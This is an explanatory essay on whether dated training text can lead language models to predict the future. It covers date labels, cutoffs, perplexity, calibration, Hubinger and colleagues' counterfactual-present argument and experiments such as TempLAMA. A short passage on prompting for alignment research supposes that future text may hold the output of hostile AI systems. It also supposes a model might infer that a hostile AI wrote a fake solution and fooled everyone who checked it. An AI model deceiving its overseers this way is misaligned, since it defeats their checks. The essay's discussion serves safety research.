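# Can dated training text make language models simulate realistic futures?

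## Dates, cutoffs and prediction in language models

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what text comes next. Suppose that in December 2026 someone gives a model the header of a newspaper dated Friday, December 5, 2036, and has it write the front page. The model could predict the page that the paper will really print that day, or it could write what someone in 2026 would invent under that header, such as a short story, a parody or an advertisement for a technology company. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of how people might use such models safely, calls the world in which someone writes the invented page a counterfactual present.

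A reporter in 2036 will mention that year's politicians, prices and gadgets without explaining them, and may well lead with something as ordinary as a bus strike. A writer in 2026 who imagines 2036 is more likely to write mostly about what makes 2036 different from 2026. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on text labelled with its date could make a model more likely to produce a real prediction. Judging whether it does requires knowing how these models work and what a "date" is in their training text.

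### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a text that starts "so long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, in this case 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the computer draws one at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Drawing words this way is called sampling, and a whole front page takes about a thousand draws.

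Because sampling is random, the same header produces a different page on each run. A model's forecast is therefore the distribution of outcomes across many pages rather than any single page. If the governing party has lost the last election in 300 of 1,000 sampled pages, the model's probability for that outcome is roughly 30 percent.

Conditioning means fixing some input, such as a date or an opening sentence, so that the model predicts what would follow from it. Every prompt does this. If the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", "Charles" is a probable next word because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting as sampling from a world in which those words appeared in the training data. On their account, conditioning on a later event also changes which earlier events are probable.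 If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. Similarly, a 2036 headline about the tenth anniversary of a treaty implies that some countries signed a treaty in 2026, and the rest of the page should be consistent with that.

However, a prompt controls only the model's input text, not the state of the world. A person can write "December 5, 2036" in any year, so including that date in a prompt doesn't establish that the year is 2036.

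### Training stages and the cutoff

A model gets its probabilities from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjust the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages that turn it into an assistant: training on instructions with suitable responses, training on pairs of responses where one is preferable, and practice on problems with checkable answers. The result is a post-trained model, the type used in commercial chatbots. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the product of pretraining on large datasets and then "substantial post-training".

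A base model will treat the newspaper's header as the top of a document and continue from there, while a post-trained model may treat it as a user's request and reply that nobody can know the future. Pretraining and post-training may also leave a model with separate values for the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year implied by a model's verb tenses comes from pretraining, while the year it gives when asked comes from post-training.

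A model's cutoff is the date when its training text ends. The horizon is the time from the cutoff to the date being predicted. According to *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a set of dated questions about financial facts, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with an official cutoff of April 30. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which came out on September 1, and Anthropic lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. If the training text ends with June 2026, a front page for December 5, 2036 has a horizon of about ten years and five months.

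A single cutoff date is a simplification. Anthropic gives one date for the end of the training data and another, the "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Li and colleagues note that for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data ended in July 2025 but reliable knowledge ended in February 2025. Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 in some domains. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines an "effective cutoff" for each source. For Wikipedia, for example, it is the date of the version that fits the model best. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a layperson who asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the rules of 2022. The boundary between a model's past and its future is therefore not sharp, and it differs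 by subject.

### Perplexity and calibration

To compare two models, researchers take real text from outside the training data and check how probable each model made it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, give the standard rule: the better model is the one that assigns the test text the higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A product of this kind shrinks as the text gets longer, so the usual measure, perplexity, corrects for length. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

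perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the words of the headline "Mayor opens bridge" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, with each word counted as one token. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, which is 4. This corresponds to a choice among four equally likely words at every step. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the extremes as 1 for a model that was certain of the whole text, and the size of the vocabulary for a model that spreads its probability evenly over every word.

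The test text must stay out of training, or the model will assign it too high a probability. Text written after the cutoff meets this condition, and how well a model predicts it is called temporal generalization. But perplexity is a fairly rough measure of foresight, because much of any newspaper consists of words like "of" and "the" and stock phrases that hardly change in ten years. A model could have a low perplexity on the real paper of December 2036 and still give most of its probability to the wrong president.

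A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70 percent of the events it gives a 70 percent chance should happen. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues observe in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that Alaska will probably have the same capital in twenty years, but that its governor is nearly impossible to predict. A calibrated model should therefore be confident about the capital and unsure about the governor.

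### Shuffled text and the clues to its date

Much of the training text for open models comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each of which mixes pages of many ages. Developers then usually shuffle the documents, so a blog post from 2011 may come right after a recipe from 2024. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces shuffling to classical statistics, where treating examples as independent random draws makes proofs easier, and objects that it destroys the chronological order people learn from.

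Dhingra and colleagues point out that training also generally ignores the documents' dates. One article has the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers and another has him at the Lakers. Both were correct when published, but a model that can't distinguish them by date can end up with low confidence in either team.

If half of the articles name the Cavaliers as LeBron James's team and half name the Lakers, a model without a date can do no better than give each team a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2 on that word. With the date, it can give the right team a probability of 1, for a perplexity of 1. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) define the value of a year as the lowest loss (the logarithm of perplexity) that a model can reach without the year minus the lowest it can reach with it. This is the mutual information between the year and the answer, given the question.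 It is one bit for James's team in this example and zero for his birthplace, which never changes. Zhao and Zhu add that shuffling makes the year useful in training because it puts conflicting versions of a fact close together, whereas neighbouring documents in date order mostly agree.

Without labels, the model has to infer the date from clues, such as "/2024/" in a web address, the name of a minister, a model of phone or a word that came into use in 2020. Hubinger and colleagues call the time of collection a hidden variable that the model must estimate. These clues are often scarce. In *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions on professional knowledge, the source's web address gave a year for 86 of 480 items, and a cautious assumption about the website dated another 133. These simple rules, applied only to addresses, could not date the remaining 261, but the prose itself holds further evidence.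 *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, uses a program that estimates a passage's date of writing from its wording. The program covers mainly the years 1831 to 1930 and returns a spread of dates instead of a single year.

### Three dates for one document

The date a training document was written can differ from the date of the events it describes and the date it was collected. For example, an actuary might write a page for a pension fund's website in May 2019 about a shortfall she expects in 2036. A web crawler might then save a copy in February 2023, which ends up in a training set.

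The pension page also shows why the newspaper prompt is hard. Today's training text often mentions 2036, in climate targets, bond maturities and science fiction, but none of it was written in 2036. A model can learn from this text how people up to 2026 wrote about 2036, but it has no examples of how people in 2036 will write.

A timestamp, strictly defined, is the date someone wrote or published a document. A date label is a timestamp that developers or users give the model with the text, as a prefix or a special tag. Some researchers use these terms more loosely. Dhingra and colleagues let a timestamp be either the date of writing or a date on which the statement holds. Li and colleagues use the month in which a fact became public, so they assign September economic figures first released in October to October.

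Collection dates are easy to get but can be badly misleading. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 crawl contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016. In RedPajama, an open training set, over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the set also includes a direct copy of Wikipedia from March of that year. Labelling such pages with the crawl date would teach the model that text from as early as 2016 was written in 2023. Publication dates, which Dhingra and colleagues took from each page's web address or code, are better, but *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that they contain errors too.

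### Ways to give a model time

Developers who want a model to take account of time have four main options:

- They can put a date label on each document, such as the prefix "year: 2014", and train one model on all periods.
- They can train a separate model for each period and send every question to the model for the right year.
- They can train on documents in date order, so that the model always has to predict text later than what it has had so far.
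- They can supply elapsed time, meaning the interval between two events or messages, such as three days, in place of a calendar date.

These methods differ in how they extend past the cutoff. A date label can be set to any date, including one in 2036, even though no training document carried that label. A separate model for 2036 can't be trained because no text from that year exists yet. Dhingra and colleagues trained one model for each year from 2010 to 2018 and used the 2018 model for anything later. Training in date order gives a model practice at looking ahead, but perhaps only a short way. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the gap between consecutive documents will usually be tiny compared with ten years. Intervals have the advantage that "three days later" means the same in 2036 as in 2026.

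### What "realistic" can mean

People who call a simulated front page realistic may mean that it is coherent or that it is plausible to readers now. On a coherent page, people's ages fit their birth years, dates fall on the right weekdays, and the budget article agrees with the election article. Coherence and plausibility are the easiest qualities to check, but a skilled writer in 2026 can invent a page that has both. An accurate prediction may even seem implausible. A reader in 2010 would probably have mistaken a genuine front page from April 2020, with its closed borders and empty cities, for fiction.

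In a stricter sense, a realistic model is a calibrated one. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, not of a single page. If the governing party loses in 30 percent of the sampled pages, the model has given that loss a 30 percent probability. Checking whether such probabilities match how often the events happen requires a large number of them, for different events.

Finally, "realistic" can mean that the events a page describes later happen. A calibrated model will still produce many pages that turn out wrong, because it spreads its probability over several futures and only one of them happens. A page can also come true by luck. Nobody can check a page dated December 2036 for another ten years, so researchers who want an answer sooner have to choose shorter horizons or use models with cutoffs well in the past to predict years that are already over.

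## The argument for date labels and the doubt about future dates

A model given a newspaper header from December 2036 could predict the real page or write what someone in 2026 would invent. Hubinger and colleagues argue that which one it does depends on what it learns about the process that collected its training text, and they base their case for date labels on this.

### The collection process as a camera

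The account starts from a simpler predictor, trained to forecast what a set of cameras will show. Suppose a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a thief is going to take the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the lens. A model that predicts the theft will forecast the same image as a model that predicts the diamond will stay put, and both will be correct because the task covers only the image.

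A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. Things happen, people write about some of them online, a crawler saves some of those pages, developers filter them, and software splits the remainder into tokens. The model receives only the tokens, but their content depends on every earlier step. For example, whether a story about a bus strike appears in the data depends on whether the drivers went on strike, the newspaper reported it and the crawler could open the page. Hubinger and colleagues call these facts hidden states, and they argue that a good predictor has to represent them. So if the real newspaper of December 2036 prints a false report, an accurate prediction of the page will contain it too.

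Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a large model only imitates individual writers and has no picture of the world around them, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, a reporter's account of a council meeting depends on what the councillors did. The researchers expect the model's picture to include more detail about a writer's immediate surroundings than about distant affairs, since modelling distant affairs improves next-token prediction only slightly. They also concede that a language model might be something else, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb. In that case it may have no consistent estimate of when a page was written, and much of the argument about future dates would not apply to it.

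A camera also operates over some period. Because developers shuffle the training text, the model has to estimate that period from the documents, which fit two different estimates. The collection might have a fixed end, say June 2026, so that it could never include a real document from 2036. Or it might be open-ended, and the crawler has not reached the pages from 2036 yet. A model that has learned a fixed end date will have trouble producing real predictions for any later date.

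Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons why a model might learn the open-ended version. Training text spans many years, so extending it by a few more should not be a strange step. The model should also be uncertain about exactly when collection stopped. Finally, developers sometimes train a model on data up to 2021 and then on data from 2022, so training can include text from after the first cutoff.

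### Future prediction and the counterfactual present

A future prediction is output that reflects the model's estimate of what text from a later date will contain. This requires the model to infer a plausible course of events between its cutoff and that date. In a counterfactual present, the model skips those events and changes today's world only enough to fit the prompt, so the output usually reads like a present-day document with a future date, such as 2036.

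In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models mostly treated text with a future date as something written in the present. A model that has never been trained on text from after its cutoff may assign a higher probability to someone writing an unusual document now than to a future document appearing in its training data. They add that direct evidence is hard to get without good interpretability tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal workings.

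Many present-day documents are written as if they came from the future. In the comments on Johannes Treutlein's essay *Training Goals for Large Language Models*, one reader was confident that people on the forum LessWrong had written posts that pretended to come from five years ahead. The first search result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future". The reader concluded that prompts alone were unlikely to produce a real textbook from a hundred years ahead, since a model could well continue such a prompt as another round of the game.

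*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay on using language models for safety research, is more optimistic about prompts. Its example prompt announces that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, then introduces the last public broadcast before the impact. The essay says a powerful model would infer how society changes before the impact, and even how long before it the broadcast would air if communications were going to fail. But the essay also says that a model ranks the possible explanations of a prompt by their likelihood, which undermines the example. Screenwriters and novelists have written many final broadcasts, but no real one exists. Unless the prompt rules out fiction, the most likely source is a script, and a more capable model should be better at recognizing that.

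### Informal tests on GPT-3.5

Hubinger and colleagues ran their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which are now several generations old. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to write as a person in the present would, even when told not to. For example, it used "today" to mean the actual present instead of the future date in the prompt.

They also gave one of these models, text-davinci-002, excerpts from newspaper articles with various dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often judged articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, including some with no obvious clues to their year that it had accepted under an earlier date. Rejections did not rise steadily with later dates, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also missed some plain dating errors, accepting a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when it was dated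 to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and a report of snow in New York dated to July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 interpreted text about the future as fiction, and that the question needed more study.

Even that cautious conclusion may go too far. They gave no count of articles or error rates. More importantly, "inauthentic" was the correct answer for an article dated 2050, because nobody in 2022 could have had a genuine one. Even an excellent forecaster would have given the same answer. The test therefore shows at most that the model distinguished past dates from future ones, and it accepted articles dated 2100, which suggests that it didn't do even this reliably.

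Hubinger and colleagues also withdrew an example that used a future date. They had a related model, text-davinci-003, continue the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. To get a more serious attempt, an earlier draft used a future date in the prompt, but they removed this example after further tests because "the effect wasn't clearly real". The published version labels the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Changing the supposed source altered the output more convincingly than changing the date. Both published samples used a setting that always takes the most probable next token, so they don't show how much probability the model gave to other continuations.

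### Whether a future prediction is better

Hubinger and colleagues described themselves as "agnostic" about which kind of output is better, because each has drawbacks for their purpose of getting useful safety research out of a model. They did not regard the counterfactual present as a defect that developers must fix.

Simulating the future is attractive because researchers will have done more work by then. A model that could predict what they will post in 2050 might let people today read some of their results early. A model limited to simulating the present can only produce what somebody might plausibly write now, even if it is capable of more. However, text from 2050 may also include the output of hostile AI systems, and an accurate prediction would reproduce it.

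Staying in the present doesn't entirely avoid that danger. A complete solution to alignment is very unlikely to appear today, so a prompt that presents one as real needs an unusual explanation. The model might infer that a hostile AI wrote the document and fooled everybody who checked it, or it might infer a milder difference from our world, such as the research field having started earlier. Developers could also remove whatever in the training text makes a solution look implausible, provided that the model doesn't simply learn to predict the filter.

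These considerations apply to research, where a good idea is useful whatever year it comes from. They don't help someone who wants to know what will be on the front page in December 2036, because only a prediction can answer that question.

### Training on genuine labels

Hubinger and colleagues thought it quite likely that developers could train a model to generalize to the future even if it doesn't do so by default. One method is to train on documents in date order, so that predicting tomorrow's text would be the same task the model practised in training. A commenter on Treutlein's essay imagined something similar, a model that predicts tomorrow's newspaper from today's. Marking how many hours later each text was written seemed important to the commenter for getting the model to simulate actual histories.

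The other method is to label every training document with its date and web address. A user could then ask for a page with a future date and the address of a reliable newspaper. The developers add the date label and can keep it true, whereas anybody can type a false date into the text of a newspaper's header. A short story set in 2036 has "2036" in its text, but its label gives the year it was written. The web address helps too, since a parody would normally appear on a different site from the paper it imitates.

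Hubinger and colleagues say the best format, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, is a block of metadata that opens with a special marker and gives the date and address in random order. Developers would insert these blocks at random points in the text. Because a block can come after a passage as well as before it, a user can put the opening marker at the end of any text and read the model's probabilities for its date. This would allow a fairly direct test for the counterfactual present. Someone could type a newspaper header dated December 2036 as ordinary text, let the model write the page, and then insert the marker. If the model's most probable date is 2026, it has treated the page as something invented in 2026.

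Date labels only help if the model can rely on them. If some training labels are wrong, the model should assign some probability to a label with a future date being another mistake. Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit to making every training label as genuine as they can, and that they make this as obvious to the model as possible. Prompts can still carry deliberately false labels, such as 2036 on a prompt written in 2026. These should be harmless unless the model has learned to predict any stream of text that resembles its training data, including prompts. By the same rule, if a page that a model wrote under a 2036 label later enters the training data, its label there should give the year the model actually wrote it.

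snimu (2025), in *separating simulacra*, a blog post that describes itself as extremely speculative, adds a useful detail. If the tag is a special token and not a string of ordinary characters, developers can prevent users from typing it. The value inside, such as the date, would remain ordinary text, so it could take values that never occurred in training. snimu also raises a possible cost. Models trained without labels have to become good at inferring who wrote a text, where and when. With the answers supplied, they may learn less of this skill. The suggested remedy is to leave the tags off perhaps 10 or 20 percent of the documents and to put them at the end of some others, so that the model has to infer them. Leaving a tag off is compatible with the rule about genuine labels, because a missing date teaches the model nothing false.

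Duderstadt and Helm (2026) report in *A Model of the Language Process* that most large language models still train on text without explicit information about time.

### A proposal for dated headlines and a reply

A participant in an online discussion about training GPT on better text gave a more concrete argument for labels. A story that opens in the year 2034 might carry the label "publication date: 1985", which would distinguish it from a document written in 2034. Someone could then prompt for the opening chapter of a university press textbook on the design of fusion power plants, labelled 2040, and the model would have to extrapolate the field's progress. Without the label, such a title would most likely come from an online comment like the participant's own. The participant thought that the publisher's name would also help, because the model would need to predict only that a serious publisher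 will still be serious in 2040.

The same participant suggested using labels to measure a model's predictions. For example, a researcher could label the headline "France enters war!" as a *New York Times* article from 2040 and compute the probability that the model gives to those words. Repeating this with other years would show how the predicted risk of war changes over time. The method needs no sampling, and it works for any event that a newspaper would report.

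However, the number it produces is hard to interpret. The probability of a headline is roughly the probability of the event multiplied by the probability that the paper reports it in exactly those words. Suppose a model assigns a 2 percent probability to France going to war at the relevant time, and one in 10,000 pages would then use this headline. The result is two in a million. If the model also makes exclamation marks half as likely in 2040 newspapers, the result drops to one in a million, although the probability of war is the same. Comparing several wordings, or comparing the headline with one that reports peace talks, would reduce this problem. One could also sample many pages and count how many report a war.

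Another participant replied that explicit labels would add less than the proposal assumed. Much text already contains clues to its date, such as a CNN interview whose web address includes "09/20/2018", and these clues probably help models to date other text from its content. Users could already put dates in prompts for GPT-3, so labels would not add a new kind of ability. This participant knew of only one direct trial of dates, by Dhingra and colleagues. Labelling Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and academic collections would take little effort because their dates are easy to find, but dating the random web pages in Common Crawl at scale would be extremely hard and perhaps a poor use of expert labour.

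The point about the effort of dating documents is strong, since a page's crawl date is easy to get but can be years later than the date of writing. The point about clues is convincing for past dates, because a model can learn from many real documents from 1995 or 2015. It is weaker for future dates, because documents that mention 2036 are mostly plans and fiction. A genuine date label is useful there because present-day documents almost never carry a false one.

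### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this could matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that, before reading a document, a model gives a 1 percent probability that it comes from text written after the cutoff and added to the corpus later. Of such later documents, one in 1,000 bears the newspaper header for December 5, 2036. Of documents written before the cutoff, one in 10,000 bears the same header as a fake. When the model meets the header, the probability that the document is genuine is

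(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The header is ten times as common in later text as in present text, but the model's prior odds were 99 to 1 that the text came from the present. Given the header, the probability of a genuine future document is still only about 9 percent, so the model should continue most such pages as fakes.

Now suppose that the date comes from a label, and that one present document in 10 million carries this label by mistake. If later documents still carry it one time in 1,000, the label is 10,000 times as common among them, and the probability of a genuine document rises to about 99 percent. If the error rate increases to one in 100,000, that probability falls to about 50 percent. A program that takes dates from the text of web pages could easily make such errors, for instance by labelling a 2019 page as 2036 because it discusses a pension shortfall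 in that year. Developers can catch these cases by deleting every label later than the day of collection.

Extra clues in the prompt can also help show that a document is genuine. To separate real research from jokes, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing the model the same post on several days, none of them April 1, together with news reports about it from reliable sources. If three such clues were independent and each ten times as common with genuine documents as with fake ones, they would raise the probability from 9 percent to 99 percent. They are unlikely to be independent, because someone who fakes a front page from 2036 will also fake its weather forecast and advertisements. Signed statements that nobody can forge would be much stronger evidence, but a user in 2026 can't produce signatures from 2036 to put in the prompt.

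Training text also contains prompts that people gave to other models, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a sufficiently unlikely opening may look like one of these. Suppose one document in 10,000 is a stored prompt, and one stored prompt in ten carries an invented label for this date. These prompts would be as common as genuine later documents with the label, and the 99 percent would fall to about 50 percent. Tags that users can't type would help, because a prompt copied from a website would lack the real tag.

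All these results depend heavily on the starting probability, as the following table shows.

| Starting probability that a document is later text | After the typed header | After the reliable label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last row corresponds to a camera with a fixed end. If the model has learned that its corpus cannot contain anything from after June 2026, every document with a later label must be an error or a fake, however rare those are. Better labels can't raise the probability that such a document is genuine above zero, but further training on text from later dates might, because it would show the model that the corpus grows.

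The calculation also assumes that the model reasons like a statistician about where documents come from, and nothing in training guarantees this. If developers delete all impossible labels, the training text will contain no "2036" label. The model's response to one will depend on how it extends what it learned from "2024", "2025" and "2026" to a new number. It might continue the changes between those years or treat any unfamiliar year like the latest one in its training text, and both responses fit that text equally well.

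### What a correct date leaves unknown

Suppose the label works, and the model gives a 99 percent probability that the page really comes from December 5, 2036. It then has to fill the page with news, some of which follows from the calendar. The United States will have held a presidential election the month before, but the date doesn't reveal who won. A politician who was 60 in December 2026 will be 70 if still alive. Labels on past documents can help a model learn how quickly prices rise or governments change, which may improve its forecasts, but they add no information from after June 2026.

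A person cut off from all news since June 2026 who then learned the correct date would be in the same position. The date would be a good reason to stop assuming that the same people are in office. A sensible forecaster would spread probability over more candidates.

A model may therefore write an unrealistic page dated 2036 either because it took the prompt for a present-day invention or because it took the date as genuine and forecast badly. In both cases the page might name the president of 2026, so the text alone often won't show which cause was responsible. The probabilities the model assigns to the document's possible dates can help to tell them apart.

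## Experiments that attach dates to training text

Web addresses were an early kind of label that could carry a date. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on texts that each had a control code, a short label for the text's source or type. The code strongly affected the output. The model continued "A knife" as a horror scene under the code "Horror" and as a four-star customer review under "Reviews".

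The label for one collection of web pages was each page's full address, which on news sites often includes the date. Keskar and colleagues write that users can make up new addresses to specify a page's topic, the people in it and "even dates". They illustrate this kind of control with sample texts, which show that it can work but not how often it does.

### One year label per sentence

Dhingra and colleagues tested dates directly. They took T5, a Google model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They split the articles into sentences and removed a name or a date from each. For example, the model had to restore "French" in a 2017 sentence about an election that could hit the euro. The labelled model learned

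P(y | x, t)

which is the probability of the missing words y, given the rest of the sentence x and the year of publication t. To supply the year, the researchers simply put a prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of the sentence.

They compared this model with one trained on the same articles for the same number of steps but without the prefix. They also included their separate models for each year, using the 2018 model for 2019 and 2020.

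All these models then filled gaps in new articles, including some from 2019 and 2020. They also completed statements from TempLAMA, a test set that Dhingra and colleagues built from the public database Wikidata. Its 50,310 statements are about facts that change over time. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for X", for instance, the correct answer is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The test's F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.

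| Model | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 | TempLAMA F1, 2010–18 | TempLAMA F1, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With year labels | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| Without labels | 11.68 | 14.37 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 13.62 | 23.30 | 28.5 | 21.8 |

On the 2019–20 articles, the labelled model had a perplexity of 13.58, compared with 14.37 for the model without labels, which means it gave the correct tokens about 6 percent more probability on average. In the training years the gain was about 3 percent. Later text was still much harder for both models to predict. From the training years to 2019–20, perplexity rose by 2.69 without labels and by 2.25 with them, so the labels removed only about a sixth of the increase. The yearly models did far worse, and Dhingra and colleagues infer that the amount of training data matters more for predicting text than whether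 the data comes from the right year.

Some of the labelled model's advantage may come from copying dates rather than from foresight. The missing words include dates, and a model with "year: 2019" in front of a sentence can copy it to fill in a missing "2019". About 2 percent of the sentences mention their own year of publication. The comparison also can't separate the effect of dates in training from the effect of dates in the test questions, because the labelled model had both and the unlabelled model had neither. Before the experiment began, T5 had trained on web pages collected in April 2019, so the first months of the "future" were not entirely new to any of these models.

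### Facts that stayed the same

The date label raised the TempLAMA score for 2019–20 from 19.8 to 22.2, but only by helping the model carry unchanged facts forward into those years. When Dhingra and colleagues examined the answers, they found that none of the models could predict the facts that changed after the training period.

For example, Jerome Powell became chair of the US Federal Reserve in February 2018, so articles from most of the training period named somebody else. When asked about 2019, the model trained without date labels named his predecessor, Janet Yellen, and the model trained with them named Powell. The labels had made the model prefer the latest answer to the most common one. This is useful, but a model that assumed 2019 would be exactly like 2018 would also have named Powell. A correct answer here therefore doesn't show whether the model was predicting 2019 or describing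 2018 under a later date.

One of the published examples looks like a real prediction but probably reflects lookahead leakage, in which knowledge of later events makes a supposed prediction look better than it is. For 2019, the labelled model placed the British politician Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party, which launched that year, while the unlabelled model still placed him in the UK Independence Party. The Brexit Party was already in the news when the crawler collected T5's web pages in April 2019.

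When Dhingra and colleagues started the training period in 2004 instead of 2010, the labelled model's F1 on news from 2019–20 fell from 29.5 to 28.8, and its lead over the unlabelled model shrank slightly. The longer labelled history should have helped if labels teach a model how the world tends to change. Dhingra and colleagues suggest that a longer period contains more facts and so requires a larger model. Model size did matter in their results over all years of TempLAMA, where labels made a 110-million-parameter model slightly worse but added 2.1 points to an 11-billion-parameter one. Today's largest models might gain more from labels, but remembering dated facts better would not by itself help them predict new ones.

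The yearly models also did worse on years after their training year than on years before it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in three large collections of web text, where models lose more performance when tested on pages newer than their training data than on older ones. One plausible reason is that articles often mention events from years earlier but can't report events that haven't happened yet.

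### Confidence about later years

A model that can't predict what a change will be may still represent that a change is likely. Dhingra and colleagues tested this with years up to 2029, although the labelled model's training data had no labels later than 2018.

The study first selected the TempLAMA statements that each model completed correctly for 2018, then moved the year forward and measured the probability of the 2018 answer, which fell for every model. In the labelled model, it fell faster for statements that had had several correct answers since 2010 than for statements with only one. This difference is sensible, because a footballer who has changed clubs before will probably do so again. It is also the study's best evidence that the model treated a later label as a later time, because a model that treated every unfamiliar year as another name for 2018 would have stayed equally confident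 in the 2018 answer.

For a second test, the researchers wrote 86 queries about where something would be in a given year. The answer was always one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries, so they could compute the entropy of the model's answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each city or country. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one city, 1 bit if it is evenly split between two, and about 7.6 bits if it spreads its probability evenly over all 200. The queries covered facts that change often, rarely or never. For instance, a model should be much less certain about the city of the next NBA All-Star Game than about the city of the Space Needle, and its uncertainty about the game should increase with the horizon.

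Both the labelled and unlabelled models ranked the groups correctly, with the highest entropy for facts that change often. The labelled model did somewhat better, since its entropy for the stable facts stayed nearly flat until 2022. After that it began to rise, even for facts that should never change. An older version of T5, not trained on the dated news, had low entropy for every kind of query in every year, so it was confident even where it was likely to be wrong.

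The experiment doesn't show why the benefit faded after 2022. Labels far from 2018 may have been unfamiliar enough to make the model less certain about everything. The queries may also be partly responsible, because the "never" group includes the locations of the Lollapalooza and South by Southwest festivals. These festivals could move, so some extra uncertainty about their locations is reasonable.

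Dhingra and colleagues caution that 86 handwritten queries are a small and probably biased sample, and that entropy combines real uncertainty about the world with the model's own lack of knowledge. They had no correct answers for the later years, so they could only check whether the model's uncertainty agreed with common sense, not whether it was calibrated. Most of those years are now over, so anyone who still has the model could check its calibration.

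### What happens when the date is wrong

A date label can improve a model's score even if the model doesn't use it as a date. Cao and Wang (2022) checked for this in *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* by altering the dates. They trained BART, a model that turns one text into another, to summarize BBC articles, write the openings of Wikipedia biographies from tables of facts, and continue Wikipedia passages using a cited news story.

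The experiments supplied dates in two ways. One was an ordinary sentence, such as "Today is 18 January 2015." The other converted the day, month and year into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network processes directly, and scaled the vectors up for larger values. The second method seems well suited to future dates because 2036 is a point further along the same line as earlier years.

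Cao and Wang found that adding dates improved results in 49 of 56 comparisons with a model that had none. For biographies from after the training period, date vectors had the best text-overlap score (31.22, against 30.48 without dates). That score alone favors vectors as the way to extend a model into the future, but Cao and Wang's other results complicate that conclusion.

They then took 2,000 samples from each dataset and replaced the true date with a false one. This changed the output considerably when the model used date sentences but much less when it used vectors, and the changes with vectors had nothing to do with time. Human judges likewise found that few of the improvements from vectors involved dates. Cao and Wang suggest that vectors may have held up better on later text because the model was less sensitive to them, and so less affected by an unfamiliar year.

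The date sentences helped the model summarize a BBC report on News Corp's finances, published on February 9, 2017. Without a date, the model's summary placed the loss in the first three months of the year, which had not finished yet. With the correct date, it wrote "the three months to December". When the researchers changed the date to August 9, the model changed the period to the second quarter, also a sensible choice. But when they changed it to March 9, the model wrote "the first three months of the year" again. It had learned to connect the publication date with the dates in the story, but not that companies report a quarter's results after the quarter ends. Simulating a front page requires a great deal of this kind of knowledge.

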